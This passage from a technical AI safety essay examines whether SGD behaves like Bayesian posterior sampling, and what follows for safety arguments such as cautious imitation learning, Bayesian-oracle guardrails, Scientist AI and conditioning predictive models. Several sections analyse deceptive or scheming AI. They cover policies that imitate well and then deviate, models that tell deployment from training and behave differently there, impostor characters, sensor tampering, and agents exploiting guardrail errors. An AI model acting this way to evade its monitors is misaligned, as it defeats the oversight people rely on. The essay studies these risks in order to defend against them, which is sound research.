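p(w | D₁, D₂) ∝ p(w) · p(D₁ | w) · p(D₂ | w),

and changing the order of the two likelihoods doesn't change their product. Suppose some lessons favour an honest disposition over a dishonest one by 5 nats, while the rest of the data favour the dishonest one by 10. The posterior favours dishonesty by a factor of e⁵, or about 150, whichever data come first. A path-dependent process that starts with the lessons could stay honest if no series of small improvements leads from the honest solution to the dishonest one.

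Some alignment plans depend on this kind of persistence. One is to train a model early on to accept correction, in the hope that it will then help its developers keep it that way. Another is to use early rewards to form values that influence everything the model learns later. If SGD sampled a posterior, the data from this early training could still help, but using it first would be no better than mixing it in later.

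Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) point out in *You Are What You Eat* that in reinforcement learning, a model's own actions produce some of its later training data. An honest model would generate different data from a dishonest one. What a model learns early could therefore have lasting effects even if every stage of training sampled its posterior exactly.

### Differences between random seeds

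In 2019, McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They changed only the random seed, which determines random choices in training such as the starting weights and the order of the batches. All the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test sentences, but their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor".

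The effect of the random seed depends on the task. In Mingard and colleagues' experiments, training runs on digits ended at many different functions, while nearly all runs on pictures of clothing ended at the same one.

Seeds can also affect how a network solves a problem. Levine describes small networks that learn the multiplication table of a finite group, a mathematical structure that describes symmetries. The networks build their answers from a few of the group's basic components, and the choice of components varies with the seed. Nobody has yet derived how often each component should appear.

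Levine also poses the coin game as a mathematical problem. In a one-dimensional version, "move right" and "go to the coin" both fit the training data perfectly if the coin is always at the right-hand end. The problem is to calculate the probability, over random starting weights, that a trained network moves right when the two rules disagree. For linear policies, the answer depends on how the game is encoded as input and not on the starting weights. For networks of finite width, the problem is unsolved even with two hidden units.

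Variation between seeds can't by itself show that training is path-dependent, because independent posterior samples differ too. Suppose 30 of 100 runs learn to move right. This could happen because the runs act like samples from a posterior that gives this rule a probability of 30%, or because chance events in the first few steps settle the outcome and favour this rule 30% of the time.

Even evidence that the starting weights determine the outcome wouldn't settle whether training approximates Bayesian inference. In the earlier example with two weights, the starting weights fixed the result of each run, yet over many runs gradient descent sampled exactly from the posterior.

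Changing the order of the data would be a better test. Researchers could give one group of networks certain lessons at the start of training and spread the same lessons throughout training for another. If the posterior claims are right, both groups should learn the unwanted rule equally often. With 200 runs per group and a rate of about 30%, a difference of ten percentage points would be roughly twice the standard error. A clear difference would count against posterior sampling and in favour of plans that rely on early lessons. But an experiment of this size could detect only common outcomes, not failures that occur once in a million runs.

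Starting several runs from the same half-trained network would show how early the outcome becomes fixed. Suppose developers finish training each of ten half-trained networks ten times, reshuffling the data each time. If the first half of training had no influence on the outcome, 30% of the runs from each network should move right, give or take 14 percentage points. If nearly all the runs from some networks move right and almost none from the others do, the first half has largely settled the outcome. Developers could then look for warning signs halfway through training, whether or not the overall proportions match a posterior.

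### The alignment case for singular learning theory

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that alignment requires understanding how training data shape a model's internal structure. Developers align models mostly by changing the data, for example by adding demonstrations of helpful behaviour or human ratings of answers. The data influence which internal structures form, and those structures determine how the model behaves on unfamiliar inputs. Two models can perform equally well in training but have different structures, so testing their behaviour isn't enough to guarantee safety.

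They also make the stronger argument that training could favour the wrong solution even if the data specify the right one perfectly. Under the free-energy formula, a posterior can put more weight on a simple solution with slightly higher loss than on a more accurate one, until the dataset is large enough. In their argument, the simple solution is a misaligned shortcut and the more accurate one is the intended behaviour.

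Suppose the shortcut differs from the intended behaviour on one training example in 10,000 and incurs 2 nats more loss on each such example. Its average excess loss is then 0.0002 nats. If the intended solution's learning coefficient is 45 higher, the posterior gives the shortcut more weight until there are about 3.4 million examples, of which about 340 distinguish the two solutions. If developers make such examples 100 times as common, the intended solution has more weight after about 22,550 examples, of which about 230 distinguish the two. Adding examples that distinguish the two therefore helps much more than adding ordinary data, provided the developers know where the shortcut fails.

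To apply this calculation to SGD, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues assume that the way SGD favours some solutions over others as training proceeds resembles the way a posterior does as data is added. This is a version of the weight-posterior claim for regions of weights, and they acknowledge that SGD doesn't necessarily find the most probable parameters. Their main evidence is a study by Carroll and colleagues of transformers trained on regression problems. During training, these networks first approached a simple solution that works on new tasks, then moved to a more complex one that memorizes the training tasks.

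This is the order the theory predicts, but deep linear networks also learn simple solutions first, for reasons that don't involve a posterior. The simple solution was also the one that generalized to new tasks, so a preference for simplicity isn't always harmful. The alignment argument holds only if the intended behaviour is more complex than the shortcut. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues find this plausible because human values involve many exceptions and subtle distinctions. But Carlsmith's estimate suggests that a model that already understands those values may need little extra complexity to pursue them. Neither argument includes a measured difference in learning coefficients.

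The parts of their case need different kinds of support.

| Part of the case | What it needs |
| --- | --- |
| Models that perform equally well in training can behave differently elsewhere | Examples such as the coin game and BERT |
| Current safety training makes shallow changes | Tests of how easily further training undoes them |
| Developers can predict how new data will change a model | Retraining experiments |
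| Training prefers a simple shortcut to the intended solution | An intended solution that is more complex, and SGD that follows the posterior |

Only the last row needs SGD to resemble a posterior sampler. Like Elliott and colleagues, Hoogland (2025), in the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, uses Bayesian theory to generate predictions to test on networks trained with SGD. He acknowledges that this leaves a gap in the theory. But a successful prediction can be useful even while the gap remains, as in the experiment where local sampling identified grids that helped a network learn the path rule faster.

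A difference in local learning coefficient, a measure of internal structure, doesn't show which of two networks would behave well in an unfamiliar situation. Developers would need separate evidence linking a particular structure to a particular behaviour.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider two objections to their programme, that trial and error may be enough and that a deep understanding of networks may be out of reach. They answer the first by comparing AI to steam engines, which became safer at high pressures as engineers came to understand thermodynamics. But Hoogland's account of the same history partly supports trial and error. After a boiler explosion killed ten people at Norwich in 1817, a parliamentary committee recommended stronger iron, safety valves and pressure tests, decades before the theory was complete. The comparison is a good reason to develop a theory, but it doesn't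 show that we need one before we can introduce practical safeguards.

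## Safety guarantees that assume a Bayesian predictor

Some researchers start with a learner that tracks many hypotheses and their posterior weights and try to prove that it will rarely cause harm, rather than trying to predict which network SGD will select. Such a proof doesn't depend on SGD sampling from a posterior if developers can obtain one another way. For realistic problems, however, developers would have to train a neural network to approximate the posterior, so they would still need to know how training behaves.

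### Acting only where the hypotheses agree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe a learner that imitates a human and can ask that human to take over at any step. It starts with a list of policies, which are rules that give the probability of each action after any history, and a prior weight for each policy. The list could contain every program that runs in linear time, with more weight on shorter ones. At each step, the imitator does the following:

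1. It computes the posterior weights of the policies from the actions the human has chosen so far.
2. It ranks the policies by weight and keeps each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and the policies ranked above it.
3. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any of the kept policies gives.
4. It acts with these probabilities and uses the leftover probability to ask the human.

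Suppose the choice is between sending a payment and waiting, and three policies remain.

| Policy | Posterior weight | Send | Wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

With α = 0.2, the imitator keeps A and B. It sends the payment with probability 0.5, waits with probability 0.3 and asks with probability 0.2. With α = 0.05, it also keeps C, so it never sends the payment on its own and asks with probability 0.7. C can therefore prevent this action with only a tenth of the weight, whereas an imitator that followed the posterior average would send the payment with probability 0.57.

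If the human's true policy is among those kept, the imitator never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the human would. This holds even if most of the weight belongs to a policy that has predicted the human perfectly and is about to deviate, as in the malign-prior argument. When that policy deviates, its predictions differ from the true policy's, so the imitator queries the human.

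### What the imitation theorems guarantee

Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α/w, the human's true policy always remains among those kept, where w is that policy's prior weight. If α is a hundredth of w, this probability is at least 99%.

If the true policy is among those kept and the imitator asks the human to act with probability θ at some step, the total chance that either of them takes a given action at that step is at most 1 + θ times the human's chance of taking it. If θ never exceeds 1% over 100 steps, any sequence of events is at most 1.01¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7 times as likely as if the human had acted throughout. An accident that the human would cause once in a million runs would happen at most about 2.7 times in a million with the imitator.

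The guarantee therefore depends on how quickly θ falls. With |A| possible actions, the expected sum of θ³ over all future steps is at most

s = |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12).

Since this sum is finite, θ has to shrink towards zero. For an event that the human would cause within t steps with a very small probability p, the theorem's bound on the imitator's probability is, to leading order,

t² · s / (ln(1/p))³.

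The bound falls to zero as p does, but extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues tested the method on a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, using 531,441 possible policies and α = 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, most of which needed no recommendation, the imitator asked an average of 487 times and no client quit. If all the policies start out equally likely, s is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, so the theorem gives almost no assurance for a run of this length. The method worked far better than the theorem guarantees, but the problem was small enough for exact Bayesian updating.

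The proof has four main premises:

- The human's exact policy is on the list.
- Developers can estimate its prior weight well enough to set α below it.
- The world responds to an action in the same way whether the human or the imitator chose it.
- The imitator computes the posterior exactly.

A low prior weight w on the true policy loosens the bound on queries to the human. Because α must be smaller than w, the bound grows with the fourth power of 1/w. Letting the human make all the early decisions can help by raising the true policy's weight. For example, if half of the weight is on policies that confidently predict the wrong action, a single observation roughly doubles the weight of the true policy.

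The premise that the exact policy is on the list is the hardest to satisfy. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that any computer model of a person will differ from the person, and they hope that a close approximation will be enough. But if every policy on the list wrongly predicts the same action in a rare emergency, the imitator could confidently take that action even though the human never would.

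### Local search and error bounds

In an online discussion of the result, Hubinger objected that developers are unlikely to train systems this way. Tracking a large population of hypotheses takes so much computation that developers would use a local search such as SGD instead, however much computing power they had. If SGD finds a deceptive network more easily than an honest one, the existence of an honest one in weight space doesn't help.

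Cohen agreed that neural networks are the harder case, which he attributed to their lack of error bounds. In his method, a hypothesis with its own goals can cause only a limited total error, because each disagreement between hypotheses leads to a question, and the answer shifts weight towards the true hypothesis. He suggested that learning algorithms with proven error bounds might be a safer basis for advanced AI. Hubinger largely accepted this but didn't expect SGD to provide such bounds, even if it is roughly Bayesian.

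Another participant suggested that running SGD from different random starting weights might produce something like the list of top hypotheses. Hubinger doubted it, because networks trained in the same way tend to behave alike. If so, agreement between them would be weak evidence that they are right.

A small number of networks wouldn't reproduce Cohen's rule even if they were perfect samples from the posterior. Suppose the true policy has a posterior weight of 0.01, and the other 0.99 belongs to a policy that is about to deviate. With α = 0.001, the exact imitator keeps both policies and asks the human. With ten independent posterior samples, the probability that all of them miss the true policy is 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90, and the imitator then has no disagreement that would make it ask. A 95% chance of including the true policy would require 299 samples, or about three million if its weight were one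 in a million.

A network that outputs the exact posterior predictive would fail too. It would give the harmful action a probability of about 0.99, the same as if a single well-supported policy took that action 99% of the time. The remaining 1% could come from ordinary randomness or from a hypothesis that gives the action a low probability, and the average doesn't show which. So the in-context claim is not enough for this guarantee, even if it holds exactly.

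Another proposal in the discussion was to train one network to abstain. Developers would place it in many artificial environments and reward accurate forecasts, with no reward or penalty for asking. The best strategy would then be to ask whenever the evidence is ambiguous, and developers could measure how closely the network followed it. Hubinger replied that a useful system would be able to distinguish deployment from training and could behave differently in deployment. The proponent answered that this is impossible if the real world is like a random draw from the training environments. The disagreement therefore depends on the premise about the true hypothesis, which is hard to defend when the artificial environments are much simpler than the real world.

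### Bounding the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies similar reasoning to a guardrail, a check that blocks an agent's proposed action if the risk is too high. Each hypothesis is a theory of the world that gives a probability that the action causes harm.

If the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the posterior weight of the true theory approaches 1. The guardrail picks the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and probability of harm. After enough data, that theory's probability of harm is at least as high as the true theory's. The theorem doesn't include a bound on how much data is enough.

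An agent's actions affect what it observes next, so its data usually aren't independent. The posterior weight of the true theory may then never approach 1, but it is unlikely to fall far below its prior weight. The inverse of the true theory's posterior weight doesn't rise on average. By a standard inequality, this implies that with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior weight never falls below δ times the prior weight.

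The guardrail selects the most plausible theories by the same rule as the imitator and uses the highest probability of harm that any of them assigns. If α is below δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, this number is never lower than the true probability of harm.

The rule can also help when sensors fail. Suppose one theory predicts actual harm and another predicts only what the sensors will record. While the sensors work, the data favour neither theory, so for a small enough α the guardrail very probably keeps both. If the first theory counts tampering with a sensor as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt at it.

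Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated agent that chose among ten actions with unknown average rewards. Any reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the episode. With 1,024 theories and equal priors, a guarantee at 95% confidence requires α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. At very low values of α, the guardrail blocked almost every action. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as a guardrail based on the posterior average, sometimes with fewer explosions and sometimes with more. The experiment therefore doesn't show a clear practical advantage for the cautious rule over averaging.

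The simulation could also update all 1,024 theories exactly, which is impossible for theories of the real world. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to estimate the posterior, and they list the effect of the network's errors as an open problem. Suppose the estimate is dangerously wrong for one action in a million. An agent that considers ten million actions will find about ten that the guardrail wrongly approves, and it may prefer those if it expects high rewards from them.

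### Training a network to approximate the posterior

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, which answers questions with probabilities and has no goals of its own. A world model generates causal theories that explain the data, and an inference machine estimates the probability of an answer by averaging over those theories. The system could use generative flow networks, which are trained to produce objects with probability proportional to a chosen reward. If the reward for a theory is its prior times its likelihood, a perfectly trained network produces theories in proportion to their posterior probabilities.

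In the coin example, one trained network would then output the biased coin 85% of the time after three heads, even if every training run ended at the same weights. The design trains the network to match the posterior, so it doesn't need SGD to sample from one. Like the in-context claim, it requires a single network to come close to the best possible outputs.

The long-term plan is to train such a system from scratch. In the short term, the proposal is to fine-tune an existing frontier model into a guardrail, which offers weaker assurances.

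*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops a formal safety argument for the long-term version. The training data label most text as a claim by a particular source, and the network must separately estimate whether the claim is true. This is meant to discourage the network from imitating human goals or repeating common mistakes. The exact posterior is the only minimum of the training objective, and developers may never reward the network for the effects of its answers on the world. A guardrail withholds an answer if the network predicts that releasing it would raise the log odds of a specified harm by too much.

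A real network won't reach the exact minimum, so Bengio and colleagues also consider imperfect ones. They call a network dangerous if using it would raise the log odds of the harm beyond a set limit, despite the guardrail. They then group networks into bands with similar loss and prove that

probability that training produces a dangerous network ≤ C · R.

Here R is the largest fraction of dangerous networks in any band under the random starting distribution, and C is a limit on how much training can multiply that fraction. The proof is a few lines of algebra, so the argument's strength depends on the values of C and R.

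The factor C reintroduces a weaker form of the function-posterior claim. If training selected networks within each band in proportion to their starting probability, C would be 1. Even when C is much larger, the theorem can still give a low bound on the risk if R is small enough. For example, if R is 10⁻¹² and C is a million, the risk is at most one in a million.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, serious harm requires a mental-health chatbot's guardrail to misjudge 100 critical messages for each of 100 users. If one network in 100 makes any given error and the errors are independent, a fraction 10^(−20,000) of networks makes all 10,000 errors. They stress that the number is illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

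The main weakness is that a single cause could produce all 10,000 errors. A network that underestimates this kind of harm for one user may well do so for everyone. If one network in 10,000 in some band has such a bias, R is at least 0.0001, and a C of 100 is enough to allow a 1% risk. A single hidden goal, as in the counting arguments for scheming, is another possible common cause, since a network with such a goal could coordinate its errors. So the disagreement is partly about whether coordinated deception requires thousands of separate changes to a network or only a few.

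The argument that C is small is that training doesn't reward networks for being dangerous. This removes one obvious reason for training to favour dangerous networks, but SGD can also have strong biases that nobody intended. In Peleg and Hein's experiment, for example, SGD found networks that generalized much better than random networks that fitted the same images, although nothing in training rewarded better generalization. That bias happened to be useful, but nobody knows how SGD's biases would affect the chance of getting a dangerous network.

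Neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice. Bengio and colleagues propose searching for dangerous networks within narrow bands of loss. Such a search could refute the claim that R is small by finding many of these networks, but it couldn't confirm the claim. They also set out requirements for converting ordinary text into attributed claims, but they don't give a finished algorithm. They haven't tested whether current training methods would make their predictor as capable as a language model.

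The theorem covers hidden goals and other coordinated errors, but not errors that merely result from limited data or computing power. A separate assumption is that the exact posterior would be safe to use behind the guardrail. This may not hold on unfamiliar inputs, because exact posterior averages performed poorly under covariate shift.

### Conditioning a predictive model

Another plan is to use a language model as a pure predictor and choose a context whose most likely continuation is useful. A user might supply the title and opening of an excellent research paper on AI safety and let the model predict the rest. This requires the in-context claim to be true, because the model has to infer what kind of author would have written the opening.

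Hubinger and his co-authors examine such plans in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). They warn that asking for a more impressive result means conditioning on something less likely, which increases the chance that the model predicts the output of a dangerous AI. Suppose the model gives a 1% probability to a world with a malign superintelligence, which would produce a paper like this half the time. In the other 99%, human researchers produce one with probability 0.01. Given the opening, the probability that the author is malign is

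0.01 × 0.5 / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01) = 34%.

If the probability that humans would write a paper as good as the one requested is only 0.0001, the figure rises to 98%. A perfect Bayesian would make this prediction, so greater accuracy doesn't remove the danger. Conditioning on a good outcome helps most when the model assigns a low probability to a malign superintelligence already existing. If that probability is well below 50%, the authors think conditioning can do much better than hoping for the good outcome.

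The plan also relies on accurate predictions in contexts that are rare or absent in training. For example, every document dated 2040 in the training data is either fiction or a mistake. A Bayesian that learned this would continue such a document as fiction, even though the user wanted a forecast of real research. A network that learned this pattern only roughly might do something else, and the log-loss argument gives little reason to trust the network in contexts that hardly affect the training loss. Language models have also failed martingale tests on data as simple as coin tosses, which adds to this doubt.

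A related view treats a language model as a mixture of characters. Suppose the context gives 99% of the weight to an honest assistant and 1% to an impostor who behaves well until an opportunity arises. Sampling each word from the posterior predictive gives the same distribution over replies as choosing a character by weight and letting it write the whole reply. Over a million such conversations, an exactly Bayesian model would therefore act as the impostor in about 10,000. Averaging over hypotheses makes a probability estimate more cautious, but it doesn't make generated text more cautious.

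Good behaviour doesn't reduce the impostor's weight either, if both characters would have written the same words. More generally, if a behaviour has any weight in the mixture and differs detectably from the rest, a suitable context can raise its probability.

### Which claim each argument needs

The table covers the safety arguments in this section and the earlier ones. "Accuracy" means how close the approximation has to be for the conclusion to follow.

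| Argument | Claim it needs | Accuracy it needs | What remains without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schemers outnumber or outweigh other high-reward models, so training will probably produce one | Function-posterior, or Solomonoff applied to training | Correct odds between rare functions that fit the same data | Uncertainty about what training selects |
| Harmful networks occupy little volume, so training will rarely find them | Function-posterior | A limit on how much more often SGD finds them than a posterior sampler would | Volume comparisons between particular networks |
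| Training prefers a simple shortcut to the intended behaviour | Weight-posterior, for regions of weights | The right region favoured at the actual size of the dataset | Local measurements and retraining experiments |
| Lessons early in training have a lasting effect | None; exact posterior sampling from a fixed dataset would contradict it | A measurable effect of data order | The same lessons as ordinary training data |
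| The malign prior applies to training | Solomonoff applied to training | Differences in program length correct to within a few bits | Matolcsi's argument about simulations |
| The imitator of Cohen and colleagues rarely causes what the human would avoid | None about SGD with an exact posterior; function-posterior if training runs supply the hypotheses | The true policy kept at nearly every step | Asking a human when separately trained networks disagree |
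| A Bayesian oracle can bound the risk of an action | None about SGD; a good estimate of the posterior over theories | Reliable estimates even for actions that an agent chose because they pass the check | A risk estimate without a guarantee |
| Scientist AI is unlikely to be dangerous | A network trained close to the posterior, and a weak form of function-posterior within each loss band | C · R well below the acceptable risk | A predictor that developers never reward for the effects of its answers |
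| Conditioning a predictor gives safe and useful work | In-context | Correct probabilities in contexts unlike the training data | Prompts that developers have to test case by case |
| A language model is a mixture of characters | In-context | Roughly correct log odds over long contexts | Hypotheses to test in experiments |
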